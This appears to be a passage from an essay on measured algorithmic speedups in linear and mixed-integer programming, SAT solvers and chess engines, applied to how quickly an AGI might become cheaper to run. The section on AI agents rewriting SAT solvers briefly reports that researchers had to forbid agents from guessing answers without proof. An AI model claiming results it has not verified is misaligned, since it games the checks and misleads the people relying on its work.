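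In 1998 the CPLEX team added as many ideas as possible from the backlog of published research, and the resulting release was more than ten times faster than the one before. Huang and colleagues recount that when Bixby and Edward Rothberg later switched off one type of cut at a time, removing Gomory's, the oldest, hurt performance the most. The case is useful for judging how much room for improvement an AI system has left, because commercial solvers had stopped improving even though published ideas could make them ten times faster.

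The total gain is much less clear than the usual figures suggest. In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 real models with a limit of 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the next, averaged the ratios, and multiplied the averages, which gave a speedup of more than 29,000-fold. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly on 1,734 models and found a 67.9-fold speedup.

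Much of the difference probably comes from the multiplication. Suppose three versions of a solver each have a time limit of 1,000 seconds. On problem A they take 100, 10 and 10 seconds. On problem B the first two run out of time and the third takes 10 seconds.

- Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives a speedup of 10 on A and 100 on B (if we count the failure as 1,000 seconds). The geometric mean is about 32.
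- Bixby's method leaves out problems that neither of two neighboring versions solved. From version 1 to version 2 only A counts, which gives 10. From version 2 to version 3 the ratios are 1 and 100, which also gives 10. The product is 100.

Neither figure is the true speedup, because nobody knows how long version 1 would have needed on B. Chaining in effect assumes that an improvement would have helped as much on the problems that were not yet solvable as on those that were. Bixby called his figure "projected".

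*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the chained number from Bixby's data to conclude that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. It treats this as a conservative estimate because the time limit makes the early solvers look faster than they were. The time limit does have that effect, but leaving out the unsolved problems biases the estimate upward.

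In 2015 Bixby put the total gain since 1991 at a factor of over 1.1 million, and *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) put it at 1.3 million. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) gives 3.5 million by 2019. Bixby's estimate of the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to Gurobi 5.0 also changed, falling from 16.2 in 2012 to 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017. The software was the same each time, so the test problems or the way of comparing them must have changed.

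Bixby liked to ask audiences whether they would rather have today's solver on a 1991 computer or a 1991 solver on today's computer. In 2015 he said the new solver on the old computer would be about 400 times faster, which implies a hardware gain of a little under 3,000-fold. Replacing his chained figure for 1991 to 2007 with Lodi's 67.9, and keeping the rest, reduces the algorithmic gain to about 2,600-fold and makes the two options roughly equal.

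Mittelmann gives an even bigger number in his March 2026 slides, a "historic" speedup of one trillion for mixed-integer programming. He gives no source, and his June 2019 slides had the same line. The number likely comes from a calculation that statisticians have used to argue that mixed-integer programming is now practical. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) multiplies a software speedup of 580,000 by a hardware speedup of 320,000 to get about 200 billion by 2013. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) extends the calculation to 2015, multiplying 780,000 by 570,000 to get about 450 billion. A few more years of software and hardware gains would take the result past a trillion.

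I don't think the trillion-fold speedup is a good estimate of what any user has experienced. The software part is the chained figure. The hardware part starts in 1993, when the TOP500 list of supercomputers began, so it probably describes the growth of supercomputers. These solvers mostly run on ordinary machines, and hardware gains on desktops have been far smaller.

### The record from 2001 to 2020

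Koch and colleagues avoided chaining by timing the 2001 and 2020 solvers directly against each other on one modern desktop. On the problems that both generations could solve within a day (56 of 60 linear programs and 105 of 339 mixed-integer programs), better algorithms made solving linear programs about 9 times faster and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster.

To measure the hardware gain separately, they ran the same old barrier code on 33 linear programs, using both an 870-megahertz Pentium III and the modern desktop. The desktop was 21 times faster on average (range 16 to 47). A second test, on network problems, showed a speedup of about 20 times, but this halved when they kept the rest of the chip busy. Hardware and software improvements together made linear programs about 180 times faster to solve and mixed-integer programs about 1,000 times faster.

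Here is how the measured gains from algorithms compare, with the halving times worked out from the speedups:

| Problems and years | Speedup from algorithms | Halving time | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.4 years | Bixby |
| Linear, 2001–2020 | 9 | 6.3 years | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer, 1991–2007, chained | 29,000 | 1.1 years | Bixby |
| Mixed-integer, 1991–2007, direct | 68 | 2.6 years | Lodi |
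| Mixed-integer, 1997–2002 | 12 | 1.4 years | Bixby and others |
| Mixed-integer, 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 4.5 years | Achterberg and Wunderling |
| Mixed-integer, 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.5 years | Koch and colleagues |

The test sets differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but the slowdown after the early 2000s looks real. It is largest for linear programs, and even the ninefold gain there came partly from having more solvers to choose from and more processor cores. Koch and colleagues say that a given algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster. They also see diminishing returns in mixed-integer programming, where each new idea helps a smaller share of problems.

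Koch and colleagues considered progress on problems that the old solvers could not finish the most impressive result, and comparisons of solving speed leave it out. Of the 149 benchmark problems that no old solver could finish in a day, the best new solver finished 123 in under ten minutes. More computing would have been a poor substitute for the new algorithms. Across the study, giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of 2 let them finish only 14 more problems.

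The number of branches helps to explain this. On one problem, the old solver examined 28,354 branches and the new solver examined one. The new solvers finished 25 of the 339 mixed-integer problems without branching, while the old ones finished two that way. If the search tree grows exponentially, a computer that is 20 times faster gets only slightly deeper into it, whereas a good cut can remove most of it.

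### What happens after a first solution

In January 2008, no one could solve zib03, a linear program with about 29 million variables and 20 million constraints. In April 2009, solving it took 139 days. Simplex did not work on it, and barrier methods needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which was hard to get then. Christian Bliek got around this by running CPLEX's barrier method with part of the data on disk. Each step took 56 hours, so the whole run was about 60 steps.

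Koch and colleagues report that about ten years later, modern solvers finished zib03 in 16.5 hours, 200 times faster than Bliek's run. If the gain was steady, the time halved about every 1.3 years. That figure combines gains from hardware and algorithms. The later machine had 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory, so nothing had to go to disk, while Bliek's run used eight threads. I would guess that avoiding the disk explains a good part of the speedup, but nobody has run the old software on the new machine to find out. The problem was still not fully solved, because nobody computed an exact corner solution until 2021.

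Koch and colleagues see a common pattern in the history of such problems, and say it is much more pronounced for mixed-integer programs:

1. A problem goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm.
2. Better algorithms and faster hardware both cut the time steadily, until people consider the problem easy.
3. After that, any further speedup comes mostly from hardware.

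Bliek's run on zib03 doesn't fit the first step perfectly, since what had been missing was largely memory.

The first AGI would be at the start of the second step, where the efficiency gains from algorithms occur. The argument depends on how long that step lasts. In optimization, it ends when a problem takes about a second to solve, because there is little reason to make it faster. An AGI would take much longer to become "easy" in this sense. Even if it cost a hundredth as much to run as an employee, people running millions of copies would still want it to be cheaper. But the step could end early if the algorithms reach a limit.

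The second step may also depend on somebody needing the speed. In the 1990s Bixby's company, CPLEX, and the computer maker SGI built a barrier solver about 40 times faster than IBM's, but airlines saw it as useful rather than essential. Then American Airlines and US Air considered merging and had to evaluate a combined fleet quickly. IBM's program took three or four hours and the new one took five minutes, and CPLEX finally broke into the airline market.

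### Graphics processors

As late as 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. GPUs are best at long runs of identical arithmetic, while solvers mostly work on tables that are nearly all zeros. This has since changed for linear programs. One newer family of methods only multiplies the table of constraints by lists of numbers, repeatedly, without solving any systems of equations. GPUs can do these multiplications quickly even when the table has many zeros.

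Mittelmann's March 2026 slides give results for 65 linear programs. The solver COPT averaged 25.3 seconds on an ordinary Intel processor. Its GPU version averaged 21.2 seconds on an Nvidia H100 and 15.1 seconds on the newer B200. The GPU version was up to 1.7 times faster, which is not much for a data-center chip, and it failed to solve one problem that the ordinary processor solved. The gain was larger for PDLP, a solver that uses the newer kind of method. PDLP averaged 421 seconds on the ordinary processor, and a GPU program from the same family averaged 41 seconds on the H100.

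GPUs look better on very large problems. One supply-chain problem in the slides has 201 million variables, about seven times as many as zib03, and COPT's GPU version solved it in 694 seconds on a B200. This time isn't comparable with the 16.5 hours for zib03, since the problems are different and the GPU programs stop once they reach a set accuracy. Some of them take much longer when more accuracy is required. On a set of quadratic problems, a close relative of linear programs, Nvidia's cuOpt took 8.3 times as long when Mittelmann tightened the tolerance from one part in ten thousand to one in a hundred million, and it solved 13 of the 21 problems instead of 19.

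It is hard to say how much of this speedup comes from hardware and how much from algorithms, because the new methods are not competitive without the new chips, and the old methods would run badly on them. If linear programming is about to speed up as it did in the 1990s, the credit will be difficult to divide.

GPUs have done less for mixed-integer programs so far. On 233 problems, cuOpt with an H100 found a workable plan for 225, almost as many as the typical commercial solver's 227. It proved its plan was the best for only 57, against 180 for the commercial solver and 97 for HiGHS, a free solver that doesn't need a GPU. Koch and colleagues had already described one obstacle, which is that extra cores are most useful when there are many branches to work on at once, while better algorithms mostly work by removing branches.

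## Boolean satisfiability solvers

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem asks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a, b and c can each be true or false, and the conditions are:

- a or b
- not a, or b
- not a, or c
- not b, or not c

The conditions are called clauses, and only one of the eight possible combinations meets them all: a false, b true, c false. If we add the clause "a or c", no combination works and the problem is unsatisfiable.

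Every extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so a problem with 300 variables has more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every SAT problem would also give fast methods for a large class of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists and that the worst cases will always take exponential time. Yet Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that modern solvers can handle real problems with millions of variables. Engineers use these solvers to check circuits and software.

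### From backtracking to clause learning

In 1962 Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published the method now called DPLL (the P is for Hilary Putnam, who worked on an earlier version). The solver guesses the value of one variable, works out everything that follows, and then guesses another. If a clause fails, it goes back and tries the other value of its latest guess. In the example above, guessing that a is true forces b and c to be true, which breaks the last clause. Guessing that a is false forces b to be true and c to be false, which solves the problem on the second try.

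The trouble with DPLL is that it can run into the same dead end many times. Take a larger problem that includes these clauses:

- if p and r, then s
- if p and s, then t
- not both s and t

Suppose the solver guesses that p is true, then q, then r. The first clause makes s true, the second makes t true, and the third fails. DPLL then changes r to false. But q had nothing to do with the failure, so when the solver later tries q as false, it may set r to true again and fail in the same way. With 20 irrelevant variables between p and r, it could fail this way about a million times.

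GRASP, a solver that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published in 1996, avoids the repetition by a method now called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL):

1. It starts from the clause that failed, which says that s and t cannot both be true.
2. It traces t back to its cause. The clause that made t true needed p and s, so p and s together are enough to cause the failure.
3. It adds a new clause, "not both p and s".
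4. It goes back to the point just after it guessed p, dropping the guesses about q and r. The new clause now makes s false, and the first clause then makes r false.

While the solver keeps that clause, it cannot repeat this mistake, whatever the value of q.

Chaff, published in 2001, made the individual steps take much less computation. A clause cannot determine the value of any variable while two of its variables are unassigned, so Chaff watches only two variables in each clause and ignores the rest until one of those two changes. It also uses a quick rule to choose the next variable to guess, whereas earlier solvers did a slow calculation each time.

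Donald Knuth has written both kinds of solver in the same plain style, without hardware tricks, so the methods themselves can be compared. Fichte and colleagues ran his programs on 200 problems with a limit of 900 seconds each. Knuth's DPLL solver, which uses plain backtracking, finished 6 on a PC from 1999 and 4 on a server from 2019. His CDCL solver, which also learns from its failures, finished 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. The newer hardware greatly helped the CDCL solver but not the DPLL solver.

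### Preprocessing, restarts and deletion

*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces what later solvers added. In 2005, SatElite simplified each problem before passing it to a CDCL solver, MiniSat, and the pair won that year's SAT competition by a wide margin. One of SatElite's main techniques is eliminating variables. For example, the clauses "x or a" and "not x, or b" together imply "a or b", so a solver can replace them with that one clause and drop x. SatElite does this only when it doesn't increase the number of clauses.

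RSat, the 2007 winner, restarted often. A restart throws away the current guesses but keeps the learned clauses, so the solver begins again with better information. RSat also remembered the last value of each variable, which saved it from redoing work after a restart.

But a solver slows down if it keeps every clause it learns. Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, counts how many separate guesses the variables in each learned clause depend on, and deletes the clauses that depend on many. By then solvers had begun to simplify the problem during the search as well as before it. From 2016, each winning solver alternated between restarting often, which suits unsatisfiable problems, and restarting rarely, which suits satisfiable ones.

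### How much faster solvers became

The measured rate of progress depends heavily on who picks the problems and when. Grace used results from the competitions of 2007 to 2011, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* quotes her finding that performance rose by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. At those rates, the computing needed for a fixed problem halves every 5 to 14 years. Retrospective surveys showed much faster progress, but on problems picked in hindsight. Grace's figure is probably too low because she left out problems that timed out.

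Fichte and colleagues took a more direct approach. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on both a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019, using the same 200 problems and 900-second limit as for Knuth's programs. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
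| Any of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The best new solver on the old machine solved 106 problems, while the best old solver on the new machine solved 93. As groups, the new solvers on the old machine and the old solvers on the new machine each solved 124.

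The tie gives a rough estimate of the algorithmic speedup. The old solvers needed the 2019 machine to solve as many problems as the new solvers did on the 1999 machine, so better algorithms gave about as large a speedup as better hardware. If the hardware gain was about 20-fold, as Koch and colleagues found for linear programming, and about 18 years separate the two groups of solvers, the halving time was a little over four years. A 10-fold hardware gain would make it 5.4 years, and a 40-fold gain 3.4 years.

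MapleSat won the 2019 competition and solved the most problems on the new machine, but it was the worst of the new solvers on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Christiano expected the same effect in chess engines.

Biere and colleagues called the experiment "bogus" because it counted wrong answers as solutions. On one problem, zChaff reported within a tenth of a second that the clauses were satisfiable, while nearly every other solver showed that they were not. Fichte and colleagues had said that they did not check the answers, and they promised to fix the problem in a longer version. Biere and colleagues said the correction would make the new solvers look much better. If so, the algorithmic speedup is larger than the tie suggests, and the halving time is shorter.

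For the SAT Museum, Biere and colleagues collected the winners of past competitions, repaired the old code so that it would run correctly, and timed every solver on identical machines with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Some of the original solvers were no longer online, so their developers had to search their old computers for copies. Biere and colleagues did this partly to rebut a claim by both inventors of GRASP that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades.

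Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, give the number of problems each solver finished on three of their test sets:

| Solver | 400 problems of 2022 | 400 problems of 2023 | 5,355 problems from past competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1997) | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
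| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Newer solvers did better on every set of problems. Progress was mostly slow, with a jump every three to five years. The measured gain depends on the problem set. Kissat-MAB solved about 40 times as many of the 2022 problems as GRASP did, but only five times as many of the larger collection.

In the last row, SBVA-CaDiCaL, the 2023 winner, solved 62 more of the 2023 problems than Kissat-MAB but 12 fewer of the 2022 problems. Entrants contribute some of the problems each year, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted problems that suited their own techniques. This bias also affects other competition data. Biere and colleagues also acknowledge that they have all organized or entered the competition and so have an interest in showing progress.

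A count of solved problems understates a speedup, because the remaining problems are much harder. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, reports results from the July 2026 competition that illustrate this. The winning single-core solver finished 276 problems with 5,000 seconds allowed for each. The group's own solver, Mallob, finished 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The 800-core entry therefore had 32 times as much computing available per problem as the single-core winner, but solved only 9% more problems. The comparison is imperfect, since the solvers differ and many cores working together waste some effort. Still, an algorithm that solves 9% more problems on one core may match the gain from many times as much hardware.

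### Solvers rewritten by AI agents

Since 2025, language models have helped improve these solvers. AE-Kissat-MAB won the 2025 competition, solving 327 of 400 problems against 321 for the runner-up, Kissat, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). Its developers used DeepSeek-R1 to analyze strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose them and Claude 3.7 to write the code, as they explain in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution and Large Language Model Collaboration*.

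AE-Kissat-MAB's whole advantage over Kissat came from satisfiable problems, where it solved 173 to Kissat's 163. It was not among the top three on unsatisfiable ones. Kissat was also essentially the 2024 version, and its developers say they spent their time on another solver (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025, *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025*).

Yu, Liang and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025). Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from 2024. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another edited the tens of thousands of lines of code. The system then tested the new solver on the 400 problems of the 2024 competition. After 70 cycles, the three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 problems, which the agents had never seen. On the same machines, AE-Kissat-MAB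 solved 334 and Kissat 331. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, but given how AE-Kissat-MAB was developed, Kissat is the fairer human baseline. The best version solved about 5% more problems than Kissat.

Each test run took about an hour on 800 processor nodes, so 70 cycles would have used up to 56,000 node-hours, plus the cost of the models. People also did much of the work, writing the testing software and rules for the agents, such as a ban on guessing an answer without proof. In an early trial of 20 cycles without those rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 made the solver much worse. The gains came quickly in the first 5 to 10 cycles and then slowed, and the agents needed about 50 cycles to overtake AE-Kissat-MAB on the 2024 problems.

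By September 2026 a different approach had produced much larger gains at a much lower price. Green and colleagues had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families of problems (sets of problems from the same source). The agent saw 80% of the problems in each family, and the researchers tested the solver on the rest. Each solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average, for a total of about $7,000.

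For each family, Green and colleagues compared the agent's specialized solver with the best of four past competition winners. The specialized solvers were on average 5 times faster including the time to check the answers, and 12 times faster excluding it. They matched or beat the old solvers on 64% of families and did worse on the rest. The fivefold gain is not a gain in general SAT solving, because each specialized solver only has to work on its own family.

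Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred of their prototypes into one general solver. It won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, which ranks solvers on satisfiable problems. The overall single-core winner was satsuma-iter+kissat, which pairs Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetry.

This matters for the premise that researchers will put enough effort into making AGI efficient, because agents can now do part of that work at low cost. But SAT is an unusually easy case for an agent, because speed is simple to measure and a small verified program can check every answer, so nobody has to trust the solver's code. The quality of an AGI's work is much harder to check, so it would be harder to tell whether a cheaper version matched the original.

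### Why structure matters

SAT solvers have improved more on problems from real applications than on random ones. A problem from a chip design contains many copies of the same parts, and most of its variables depend on only a few others. A clause learned from one failure can therefore rule out a large part of the search, and preprocessing can remove variables that only stand for intermediate results. In a random problem, each clause links variables that are otherwise unconnected, so a learned clause tends to be long and rule out little.

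The best method also depends on the problem's structure. Some problems consist of conditions such as "an odd number of these variables are true". CDCL can need exponentially many steps to show that a set of such conditions is contradictory, while Gauss-Jordan elimination takes polynomial time, because the conditions are linear equations. It doesn't help with most other SAT problems, which are not made up of linear equations.

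Many of the specialist solvers that Green and colleagues' agents wrote recover the original problem from the clauses and solve that instead. In one family, the problem is whether a given number of rooks fits on a chessboard, expressed as thousands of true-or-false conditions. The specialist solver recognizes the board, counts the rows, and reports that there are too many rooks.

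## Chess engines after Deep Blue

Like a SAT solver, a chess program searches a tree of possibilities, but it can almost never reach the end of the tree. It looks a limited number of moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks its move from those estimates. Since 1997, programmers have cut the computing this takes by a factor that could be 50 or 100,000, depending on which old machine one starts from and how well the new program has to play.

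### How an engine chooses a move

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips that did most of Deep Blue's computation, traces the method that modern engines share to a 1949 design by the mathematician Claude Shannon (*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, 1999). An evaluation function gives a position a score, usually the program's lead measured in pawns. The program scores the positions at the end of its search and works backward. It takes the highest score among the available moves on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's, because a good opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. This method is called minimax search, and one move by one player is called a ply.

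Alpha-beta pruning skips most of the tree without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that another move would let the opponent take its queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies. Pruning saves nothing if the program tries the worst moves first, but it lets the program search about twice as deep in the same time if it usually tries the best moves first. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions for each move, and Hsu calculates that pruning made its search up to 40 billion times faster.

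A search that stops at a fixed depth makes mistakes. If the last move it considers is a queen taking a pawn, it counts the pawn and misses that the opponent can take the queen. Quiescence search avoids this by following captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is calm. Hsu cites an early test in which a program with quiescence search played as well as a program without it that looked four plies further ahead. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions by two to four, while searching four more plies multiplies it by up to a thousand. So the idea gave a speedup of up to 250 to 500 times, and programmers were already using it in the 1970s.

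Engines also keep a transposition table, a store of positions they have already examined, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

### What a rating means

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%.

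Chess ratings measure only relative strength, so a program's rating depends on the opponents it has met. Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so comparing them with Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 relies on old games between engines and people. Matches between versions of one engine also tend to exaggerate the difference in strength between them. Version 13 of Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, was 631 points stronger than version 3 in its developers' own matches, but 379 points stronger on a list that compares many engines.

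### Deep Blue and the phone

Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors controlling 480 chess chips. Hsu gives its sustained speed as 200 million positions a second, the figure people usually quote. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report an average of 126 million in the longer searches of the 1997 match. In three minutes the machine looked about 12 plies ahead on every line, and up to about 40 on the most forcing ones.

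Deep Blue's designers knew that it wasted computation. Its chess chips had no transposition table. The team also left out null-move pruning, which gives the opponent a free move and stops searching the line if the position is still good enough, because the evidence for it seemed too thin. Hsu estimated that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster. After the 1996 version lost to Kasparov, the team instead spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000.

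The phone that won in Buenos Aires in 2009 examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*. That is a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. The Argentine newspaper La Nación confirmed the win in *Pocket Fritz 4 imbatible para los humanos* and ranked the program's play with that of the world's top 50 players.

HIARCS gives the phone a higher performance rating of 2,938, above Kasparov's best. But when a player wins nearly all of ten games, a single result can change the rating a lot. By the Elo formula, 9.5 points out of ten puts a player about 510 points above the average opponent, and 9 out of ten only about 380. One more draw in place of a win would have lowered the rating by about 130 points, so the phone may have been somewhat weaker than Deep Blue.

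The ten-thousandfold gap in positions is not a ten-thousandfold gap in computing, because engines do different amounts of work on each position. Here are three ways to compare the machines:

- In positions per second, Deep Blue was 10,000 times as fast.
- Hsu says an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chess chip did for one position. That makes Deep Blue equivalent to about 8 trillion instructions a second. If the 528-megahertz phone carried out one instruction per clock cycle, the ratio was about 15,000.
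- IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion arithmetic operations a second, which can hardly include the chess chips. That is only about 22 times the phone's clock rate.

The 40,000 figure is the computation needed to imitate a circuit that evaluated thousands of features at once, which nobody writing a chess program for a phone would do. Campbell and colleagues point out that in ordinary software a better evaluation can slow a program so much that it plays worse, whereas on their chips the evaluation took the same time however many features it used. Pocket Fritz had to limit its computation, but it still spent at least 26,000 clock cycles on each position.

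### A modern engine on an old computer

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on LessWrong, describes a cleaner test. Hippke had Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network, play 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older engines. He slowed the copies by limiting how many positions they could examine, then worked out which year's processors would have run the engine at that speed.

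Stockfish 8 still rated about 3,000 when run at the speed of a 300-megahertz Pentium II, an ordinary PC processor of 1997. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions a second, about the speed of a 100-megahertz 486 processor from 1994. So desktop computers could have played champion-level chess three years before Deep Blue won, but nobody knew how to write the program. Hippke estimated this hardware overhang at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

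He measured it again in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using the number of positions Stockfish itself examines per second on various machines. By this measure, Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware. PC programs of the time reached that level around 2006, so the overhang was about ten years, compared with the fifteen his earlier graph had suggested.

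The speeds he lists seem to allow an earlier date, though. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second. His ratings assume 22.5 seconds per move, so that machine would examine about 140,000 positions per move, which corresponds to a rating of nearly 2,980 in his results.

Hippke ran Stockfish unchanged, and guesses that programmers might make it a few times faster by adapting it to an old machine. But he also left the slowed copies with more memory than most old machines had, which he thinks added only a few points to their ratings.

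The overhang was smaller for Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network. It needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, and its larger networks may not run on old machines. Hippke concluded from this that if AGI needs a new type of chip, the world's stock of older chips will not add to the overhang.

### Which old machine to compare with

If Deep Blue is counted as running 8 trillion instructions a second, it used over 100,000 times as much computing as the 486 that would have been enough for Stockfish 8 to match it. That implies the computing needed halved about every 1.1 years from 1997 to 2016. The true factor is probably smaller, because the instruction count overstates Deep Blue's computing.

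Christiano preferred to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, a PC program that won the 1995 world computer championship. From Hippke's graphs, he concluded that twenty years of progress would have let a team win that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing Fritz used, which means the computing needed halved every 3.5 years. Over the same period hardware improved by well over 1,000 times, so by this measure software mattered several times less than hardware, even though investment in chess software had grown much faster.

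Much of the difference between 50 and 100,000 comes from the starting point. Fritz's programmers wrote for ordinary PCs and had to use computation sparingly, whereas IBM reached champion level first by building special hardware. The first AGI could resemble either, depending on whether its developers had needed to make earlier models cheap to run.

### An old engine on a modern computer

Christiano added that if the target is 2015 strength, software instead looks far more important than hardware. The old programs barely improve when run faster, and no realistic amount of computing would bring them up to modern strength.

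Hippke could not measure this with Rebel 6.0 because the program lost all 1,000 games. Rebel programs were among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Rating lists put Rebel 6.0 at 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium and Stockfish 13 at 3,544. Hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games for a gap that size, but the usual Elo formula predicts about one in 330, or about three in 1,000. Rebel should also have been stronger on a modern machine, so three or more draws would have been normal. The lack of any draws suggests that the real gap was at least as large as the lists imply.

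Hippke had more success comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one, with a range of 30 to 35. The computing needed to play at a given level therefore halved every 1.6 years. Over the same period, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish, doubling in speed every 2.7 years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing raised its rating by 189 points, which closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, though he expected the result to hold for longer ones.

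### Why the speedup depends on the level

Chess players on forums often say that doubling the computing adds about 70 Elo points. Hippke found that the gain varies enormously. He started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move and halved its computing twelve times, measuring the loss at each step. Single steps are noisy, so this table groups them into three 16-fold cuts:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
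|---|---|---|
| From 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 |
| From 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 |
| From 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 |

The numbers are rough because Hippke played only 100 games per step in the top half of the range, and the result of such a match can easily be off by 25 points. Other engines also have different curves. Houdini 3, a 2013 engine, gained 303 points when it went from 2,000 positions per move to 4,000 and still gained 79 when it went from 2 million to 4 million, so it had diminishing returns too. Ken Thompson also saw them in the 1970s with his chess machine Belle, which gained about 200 points for each extra ply up to a rating of 2,000 and less after that.

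Because of these diminishing returns, the same software improvement can be a small speedup or a large one. Suppose an improvement adds 100 points at every level. An engine without it would need 1.4 times the computing to catch up in the bottom row of the table, 2 times in the middle row and about 17 times in the top row.

One reader of Hippke's results suggested a toy model. Let C be the amount of computing and t the time, and ignore all constants:

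Elo = ln(ln C) + t

Better software adds the same number of rating points every year, while each doubling of computing adds fewer than the one before. If computing grows over time as C = e^t, the rating is ln t + t, where ln t comes from hardware and t from software. The rating then rises at the rate 1/t + 1, so most of the gains come from hardware at first and from software later.

The model also gives the speedup at any level L. The computing needed is exp(e^L) at time zero and exp(e^(L−T)) after a time T, so the speedup is

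exp(e^L × (1 − e^(−T)))

With T = 1, that is about 6 at level 1, 107 at level 2 and 330,000 at level 3. The units are arbitrary and the model is only a guess from the shape of a graph, but it reproduces Christiano's two answers.

### How much was hardware

Grace estimated in 2013 that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that about half of this came from hardware. She called the hardware estimates very noisy. She based them on comparisons between engines and on rules of thumb from forums, such as 60 points for doubling a processor's speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors.

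The effects of better hardware and better software are hard to separate because the two often change together. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has published engine ratings since 1984, switched to processors with twice the speed and four times the cores, and the average program gained 120 points. At the same time Rybka 3, a much stronger engine, took over the top of the list. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the 2008 jump was the most notable on the list from 1984 to 2018, equal to about four years of normal progress.

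Grace had one good reason to think that hardware did not account for all of the improvement. Two earlier researchers had attributed about 200 points to each extra ply that faster machines allowed between 1978 and 1989, which would leave almost no software progress in those years. She found that implausible.

Her estimate that software contributed half of the gains is also a share of Elo points, so it does not translate into a speedup. With diminishing returns, matching 25 points a year from software would take little extra computing at a rating of 2,000 and a great deal at 3,300. The hardware half includes the effect of spending on more computing as well as better chips. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* found that designers in chess and four other fields spent money to increase their computing faster than hardware improved.

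### Neural networks and donated computers

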